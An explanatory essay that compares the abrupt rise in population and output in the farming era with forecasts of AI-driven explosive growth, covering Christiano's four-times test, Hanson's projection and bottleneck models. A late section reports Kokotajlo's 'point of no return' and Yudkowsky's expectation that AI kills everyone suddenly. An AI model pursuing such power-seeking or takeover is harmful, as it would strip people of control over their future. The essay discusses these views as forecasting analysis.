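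| 2,500–2,000 | The largest settlements cover hundreds of hectares |

The first fields produced little. Stevens and his co-authors estimate that domestication eventually raised the yield of broomcorn millet by 546% and that of foxtail millet by 1,180%, though they had to take some of the figures from rice. The gains came gradually, as plants with larger grains and fuller heads became more common. About half of the increase in grain width came after 4000 BC.

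People also kept eating wild food for a long time. Millet leaves a different carbon signature in bone from most of the region's wild plants, so researchers can estimate from skeletons roughly how much of it people and animals ate. Before 4,000 BC diets varied widely from village to village, while most later groups ate a lot of millet. Dogs and pigs also came to eat more millet. At early sites about half of the dogs ate mostly millet or scraps of it, and a thousand years later all the sampled dogs ate a substantial amount.

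Higher yields then pushed farmers outwards. Millet fields had to lie fallow regularly, so 50 people required some 30 to 36 hectares even on the best soils, compared with about 8 for wet rice. The land within an hour's walk of a village could feed perhaps 2,000 people. As a village approached its limit, some families left to clear land elsewhere. The Yangshao, a millet-growing culture, eventually covered about 430,000 square kilometres, several times the area of any rice-growing culture to the south at that time.

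This sequence fits a population surge in the fourth millennium BC better than any theory based on the first cultivation does. But the fit is loose, because the number of known sites was already climbing between 5000 and 4000 BC. In part of the central plains, radiocarbon dates suggest a boom as early as 6000 to 5600 BC, followed by a decline that lasted about a thousand years.

### Milk, ploughs, irrigation and towns

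Slow domestication explains less of the delay in western Asia, where the cereals were fully domesticated by about 7,000 BC. The delay after that had more to do with the spread of farming and with new ways of using land and animals.

At first people kept animals mainly for meat. Later they also used them for milk, wool, pulling power and manure, a change archaeologists call the secondary products revolution. A cow can feed a family for years if it is milked instead of slaughtered. An ox that pulls a plough lets a household work more land, and manure lets the household rest its fields less often. Earlier research cited in *Subsistence and population development from the Middle Neolithic B* (Johannsen, Laabs and colleagues, 2024) links these practices to population booms in the Middle East and Europe in the fourth and third millennia BC.

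Irrigation let people farm river plains with too little rain for crops, including southern Mesopotamia, where the first cities arose after 4000 BC. Towns were probably more a result of population growth than a source of it. Stevens and colleagues calculate that a millet-farming settlement of more than about 40 hectares needed grain from other villages. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) cites evidence that ancient and early modern cities had lower birth rates and higher death rates than the countryside, so they needed a steady supply of newcomers. Towns could still have raised output indirectly, through trade and specialised work.

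Each of these steps could be reversed. In southern Scandinavia, some communities went back to foraging in the centuries after 2,800 BC, while others relied more on herds. Cereal farming did not revive strongly until about 2,350 BC. Johannsen and colleagues find that population also rose from then.

If world population did double between 4000 and 3000 BC, no single invention seems to have caused it. Northern China had better millet and more pigs, the Middle East had ploughs, milk and irrigation, and farmers were only just reaching Britain and Scandinavia. These regional changes overlapped, and by then farming populations were large enough for their growth to show in the world total.

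### Did farmers run out of new climates?

Mishra and Tol estimated how much of the world had a climate in which people could farm. For each date, they plotted the temperature and rainfall of every place where HYDE shows cropland and drew the tightest boundary around those points. They then counted all the land in the world whose climate fell inside the boundary.

In 9,000 BC, people farmed only where the average temperature was 9 to 18°C and annual rainfall was 0.2 to 0.8 metres. About 5 million square kilometres had such a climate then, compared with 125 million by year 0.

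| Period (BC) | Change in suitable land (million km²) | Total at end of period (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000–8,000 | +30.8 | 36.2 |
| 8,000–7,000 | +11.4 | 47.7 |
| 7,000–6,000 | +31.5 | 79.2 |
| 6,000–5,000 | +7.8 | 87.0 |
| 5,000–4,000 | +22.8 | 109.7 |
| 4,000–3,000 | +0.3 | 110.1 |
| 3,000–2,000 | +15.0 | 125.1 |
| 2,000–0 | −0.2 | 124.8 |

Mishra and Tol attribute almost all of this increase to better technique. Changes in climate added less than 1% of the total, and rising seas took away about 3%.

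This seems at first to fit badly with a jump after 4,000 BC. By then, farmers had mastered climates covering nearly 90% of the final area, and they added almost nothing in the next millennium. If new climates had driven population growth directly, growth should have been fastest thousands of years earlier.

But land with a suitable climate could go unfarmed for a long time. The ArchaeoGLOBE survey found farming still thinly spread in 4,000 BC. A jump is therefore still possible if farmers spent the next millennium filling land they already knew how to use, or getting more food from each field.

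The estimate is also much rougher than the table makes it look. One unusual field can stretch the boundary and add millions of square kilometres. The final total covers most of the world's ice-free land, including deserts, because irrigated fields in very dry places count. "Technique" means whatever sea level, ice and climate don't explain, so it includes both new crops and farmers moving into places they could have farmed before. The cropland data come from HYDE, whose population figures show no jump after 4,000 BC, so the lack of a surge in suitable land is not independent evidence against such a jump.

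### What kept growth so slow

Even in the millennium when the population doubled in Kremer's estimates, it grew by only 0.07% a year. Human fertility allows far faster growth, so births can't have limited growth over the long run.

The European booms suggest that a population soon reaches the limit set by a new way of producing food, and then cannot grow further until the next improvement. Over thousands of years, it can grow only as fast as that limit rises.

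Richerson and colleagues extended their model of crowding to people who look for better methods when food is short. Population grows at the rate m(y − s), where y is income per person, s is subsistence and m measures how strongly population responds to income. Methods improve at the rate a(i − y), where i is the income at which people stop looking for improvements and a measures how readily they find them. Population and methods eventually grow at the same rate:

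g = a·m·(i − s) / (a + m)

Suppose population would grow by 1% a year at income i, and methods would improve by 0.07% a year at subsistence. Long-run growth is then about 0.065% a year. If population responds twice as strongly to income, growth rises only to 0.068%, but if people instead find improvements twice as readily, it rises to 0.123%. A jump like the one in Kremer's table therefore requires people to improve their use of land faster or expand onto new land faster, but it requires hardly any change in fertility.

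Farming made lasting improvement easier. When foragers multiply, they tend to exhaust the animals they hunt, whereas farmers who multiply can plant more. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) think in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* that this gave farming explosive potential, though the potential is hard to detect until several thousand years after farming began.

What held improvement back is less clear. Crops were one limit in northern China, where millet took some 4,000 years to domesticate. Human bodies also had to adapt to new diets and to the diseases of crowded villages. Wars, failed harvests and exhausted soils undid some of the gains.

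In their 2009 article, Richerson and his colleagues suspected that the main limit was social. People had to develop rules for owning land, settling disputes and working together in large groups before they could make full use of better techniques. They offered little direct evidence. The first states in Mesopotamia appeared around 3500 BC, in the middle of the supposed jump, which fits the idea. But a growing population could also have made states possible, and we can't tell from the date which came first.

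## What the episode implies for rapid growth transitions today

A single jump in growth during the farming era would be a precedent for a jump caused by AI. Some people expect AI to speed up growth gradually, partly because they think growth has always sped up that way, and one earlier jump would be enough to defeat this argument.

The episode removes a reason for thinking that a jump can't happen, but it doesn't show how likely one is. Christiano had meant his factor of four to go beyond any plausible historical precedent, but he accepted that he had been wrong when someone pointed out the two cases that Kokotajlo and AI Impacts had found. He suspected that the farming-era jumps would gradually look less sharp as the data improved, but thought a factor of four would still not look that extreme. He kept his estimate at about 30% for the chance that AI would cause a one-year doubling with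 no four-year doubling before it.

### The four-times test today

To apply the test now, we need the fastest doubling of world output so far. In DeLong's series without the adjustment for new goods, that doubling took just under 15 years, from 1950 to about 1965. A new doubling would pass the test if it took less than about 3.7 years, which requires average growth of about 21% a year. With the adjustment, the fastest doubling took about 13 years, and a new one would have to take less than 3.2 years.

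World growth is far below this. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.4% growth in 2027, according to The Korea Times, and even at that rate output would take about 21 years to double. The table starts from the 15-year doubling and applies jumps as large as those in DeLong's prehistoric figures.

| Speed-up | Doubling time | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, the minimum | 3.7 years | 21 |
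| 5.7 times, as after 4,000 BC in the preferred series | 2.6 years | 30 |
| 17 times, as after 4,000 BC with constant income | 10 months | 120 |

Fast growth alone would not be enough, because the maximum doubling time gets shorter as growth speeds up. If output first doubled in seven years, at about 10% a year, the next doubling would have to take less than 21 months, at almost 50% a year.

Many definitions of explosive growth are based only on the growth rate. Open Philanthropy's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* used a colleague's definition of transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year. On the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), the researcher Tamay Besiroglu defined explosive growth as a roughly tenfold increase in the growth rate, and compared it to the increase since the farming era. Growth could reach either rate suddenly or gradually.

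A jump could also pass the four-times test and still count as slow by Christiano's best-known condition, which requires only that output double within four years before it doubles within one. Suppose output doubled in three years, straight from today's growth rates, and later doubled again in one year. The three-year doubling would pass the test, and because it came before the one-year doubling, it would also meet Christiano's condition.

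The condition matters to people who expect very powerful AI soon. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2031. For that takeoff to be slow, output must also double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. If it grows by 3.4% in 2027, it must then grow by about 25% a year for three years. Regardless of what happened in 4,000 BC, anyone who expects ordinary growth until 2030 and a one-year doubling in 2031 is predicting a jump.

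Economic statistics so far show little sign of either path. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators that should change if AI is about to cause explosive growth. In July 2026, output growth was close to its historical average, and productivity growth showed no break. Two indicators, the share of income going to owners of capital and the share of software and research in business assets, counted as strong evidence of a transformation. Both were continuing long upward trends, and the lab saw no decisive evidence overall. The International Monetary Fund thinks it "remains to be seen" whether AI spending will speed up productivity growth, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

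### Hanson's projection of a doubling time of weeks

Hanson used the record to predict the size of the next jump. In his preferred model, each new mode shortened the doubling time by a similar proportion. He counted how many times the doubling time had halved: 7.3 times between the growth of animal brains and hunting, 7.9 times between hunting and farming, and 7.2 times between farming and industry. If the next mode follows the same pattern, its doubling time will be

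T = 6.3 years / 2^k

Here 6.3 years is the model's doubling time for industry, and k is one of those three numbers. Hanson's results were 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

Hanson illustrated this with a new growth mode that first has a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BC and 2040. He admitted it was hard to see how an economy could grow so fast, but said a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

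Only two economic transitions support the projection, because one of the three closely matching results comes from brain size, which isn't output. The starting doubling time of 6.3 years is also a model estimate, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. Starting from the 23 years implied by growth in 2026 would give a doubling time of about five to eight weeks, so the choice of starting point matters less than the number of transitions.

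The choice of model matters much more. Hanson's sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, but applying the same method to it gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, an 80-fold range. In that model the economy now doubles every 15 years, so a move to a four-year doubling time would not pass the four-times test.

The estimate based on farming depends on how slowly foragers multiplied, which is the least certain part of the record. If they multiplied at Deevey's rate for the end of the ice age, farming sped up growth about 25-fold instead of 250-fold, and an equal speedup over industrial growth would give a doubling time of three months. If all foragers multiplied as fast as those in Wyoming and Colorado apparently did, farming cut the doubling time by slightly less than half, and an equal speedup today would give a doubling time of more than three years.

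The record provides even less evidence about timing. If the industrial mode had lasted only until it had multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson counted in other ways and got 2067 and 2075, or 2072 and 2120 when he used the brain-growth era. He thought the growth rates were more reliable than the dates, but the dates are so uncertain that this doesn't make the rates reliable.

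### Could a small automated sector cause a jump?

Christiano accepted that growth could in principle jump when people began to produce more food than they found, and he thought the same could happen with AI. He imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. He still thought this was unlikely to cause a fast takeoff, because the numbers were not extreme enough and the automated part would depend on the rest of the economy.

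Adding two sectors together, as was done earlier for foragers and farmers, gives a rough check. Suppose the automated sector doubles at a constant rate while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. The second column compares the most abrupt doubling of total output with the fastest of the earlier doublings, which include the 15-year doubling after 1950.

| Time for the automated sector to double | Largest speed-up in total output | Passes the four-times test? | One-year doubling with no four-year doubling first? |
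|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 3 times | No | No |
| 1 year | about 6 times | Yes | No |
| 6 months | about 12 times | Yes | Yes |

In the first two rows, total output never doubles within a year, because slower growth in the rest of the economy always reduces the total growth rate a little. For output to double in one year without first doubling in four years, the automated sector would have to double in about seven months or less. So Christiano's judgement holds for his best-known condition, but it is less secure for the general test, which a sector that doubles every year would pass.

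That leaves his other reason, that the two parts of the economy depend on each other. A calorie of wheat can replace a calorie of game, so farming could grow without waiting for hunting to improve. AI may not be able to replace everything people do. *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* gives a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, in which automation multiplies productivity in research by

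1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Here ρ is the share of tasks that only people can do, and λ is AI's productivity at the other tasks relative to people's. If AI takes over 30% of the tasks and is infinitely productive at them, overall productivity rises by only 43%. If AI is ten times as productive as people, it must take over about 56% of the tasks before overall productivity doubles.

Different assumptions can almost remove this limit. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model assumes that abundant machine work can make up for slow growth in work that only people can do. The column cites Jones and Tonetti (2026) for the opposite case, in which each additional AI worker adds less than the last because human tasks become the bottleneck.

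If bottlenecks of this kind are strong, AI should raise growth more gradually than farming did. They would matter much less if machines could do nearly all work, including building more machines. The farming precedent can't show which case is closer to the truth, because foraging was never a bottleneck for farming.

### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring takeoff by output

Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts analysis, has separately argued that world output is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two could come years apart.

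To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design new products, build factories and make AI cheap enough to use in millions of jobs. Gaining political or military power might take much less. One very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be too expensive to replace office workers but still worth its price to a political faction. Governments might also keep their best systems to themselves. Kokotajlo claimed only that growth is a noisy guide to when the point of no return will come, not that this point would certainly come before growth sped up.

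Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of attempts to build superhuman AI, holds an extreme version of this view. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his main expectation that growth stays at 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds, in which case a takeoff would never appear in output data.

Kokotajlo gave the example of European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before world growth had clearly accelerated. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his view less than he had thought. Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because companies could develop and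 sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies.

Farming is arguably a better example for Kokotajlo's argument. People in western Asia had fully domesticated cereals by about 7000 BC, about 3,000 years before the jump in DeLong's figures. Anyone tracking only world output would have missed the most important change until long after it happened.

Output may also become harder to measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that major new products make economic output ambiguous, and physical growth in goods, buildings and infrastructure is easier to measure. If AI creates many things that nobody could buy before, an adjustment like DeLong's for new goods could determine whether a doubling passes the test.

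### How similar are the two transitions?

The most obvious difference is speed. Even the abrupt doubling after 4,000 BC took about 40 generations, whereas a doubling in 3.7 years would happen within one term of many governments. People in the Neolithic had centuries to develop rules about land and learn to live in larger settlements. The Neolithic is a precedent for the shape of a growth curve, so we can learn little from it about how well people would cope with the same shape in a few years.

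The comparison suggests that a transition can be abrupt by the four-times test and still come with long warning, because the new way of living is plain to see in some places well before the jump. If we speed up prehistory 270 times, so that the thousand-year doubling takes 3.7 years, people in southwest Asia start cultivating crops about 20 years before the jump. Farming then takes about 11 years to spread from northern Syria to Denmark.

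The source of growth also differs. Farmers produced more mainly by having more children and bringing more land under crops. Computers can be built faster than children grow up. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that computing power per person can increase, unlike the number of human brains per person. In a Malthusian economy, additional people eat the additional food, but additional machines could make those who own or tax them richer.

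The growth of early farming depended less on births than on land and better ways of using it. Growth from AI could likewise depend on energy, factories and work that still requires people, so AI might not cause a much sharper jump than farming did, even though machines multiply faster than people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that growth driven by robots would start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first general-purpose ones.

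World output in 4,000 BC was also the sum of mostly unconnected economies, so sharp local booms at different times were smoothed out in the total. Today one company can offer a new AI model to customers in most countries on the same day, so there should be less smoothing. But growth is still uneven. The Korea Times reported that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of AI-related equipment, and that 32 countries produce 95% of world growth. An AI boom could make a few economies double very quickly while the world total rises more smoothly, much as it did when farming spread.

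### Farming in recent work on AI and growth

Farming plays a small part in much of the recent work on AI and growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest to using it. It cites Hanson's study, which includes farming as one of its growth modes, as earlier support for the possibility of explosive growth around the middle of this century. But its main argument comes from economic models in which AI automates research and new ideas then make it easier to find more. That argument doesn't depend on whether anything unusual happened in 4,000 BC.

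*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) arrives at a growth pattern similar to Hanson's without relying on prehistory. AI technology first improves exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the research, the growth rate climbs until it settles at a higher constant rate set by the speed of machines. The growth rate rises continuously, but that doesn't rule out a jump, as the earlier example of foragers and farmers showed. However, the paper is about technology, and economic output could respond more slowly.

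Others use the Industrial Revolution as their precedent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines a transformation as something at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) bases one scenario on several industrial revolutions. It estimates that annual growth rose from 0.54% to 1.20% in the second (about 1870 to 1914) and from 1.20% to 2.50% in the third (after 1970). If AI likewise doubled the 2026 growth rate, output would double about every 11 years, which would be a historic change but nowhere near enough to pass the four-times test.

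A third group of forecasts starts from the tasks that AI might automate. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), which collects such forecasts, includes a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which growth rises to about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years. At that rate, output doubles in just over four years, slightly too slowly to pass even if growth reached 18% in a single step. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30% or more, which would be fast enough. Its lowest scenario, based on work by Daron Acemoglu, has AI adding only about 0.12% a year.

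*Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* comes close to rejecting farming as a precedent. It opens with a passage by Steven Landsburg listing the invention of agriculture among events that hardly changed how well people lived. It then considers whether AI will break the trend of about 2% annual growth in American income per person, which has lasted 150 years despite electricity and computers. That trend is a reasonable benchmark for income, since farming may have raised total output without making anyone richer, but it is less useful for judging whether total output can jump.

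### Which past events count?

The answer depends largely on which of these benchmarks we choose. In DeLong's 1998 series, world output doubled about 15 to 17 times between 10,000 BC and AD 2000, depending on the treatment of new goods. One or two of those doublings were abrupt by the four-times test. If we count only from 3,000 BC, there were 13 to 15 doublings, and none passed. If we count only the two great transitions in how people made a living, one passed. These fractions are all correct for that series, and none is the obvious one to apply to AI.

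*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend heavily on choices such as how far back people look and what shape they assume technological progress has. It gives the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who traces accelerating progress back to the Big Bang. Another example is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output in the early twentieth century and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini think that people who treat a transformation as inevitable carry a heavy burden of argument.

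Someone can accept that criticism and still learn something from the farming era. Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than people might suppose. Christiano answered that his own reading of history had only ever been "maybe, maybe not", which he still considered an important correction to the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Because history left the question open, he had to look at developments in AI itself. His main argument for a slow takeoff, drawn from those developments, is that a weaker version of a powerful AI is easier to build and should already have large effects on the economy.
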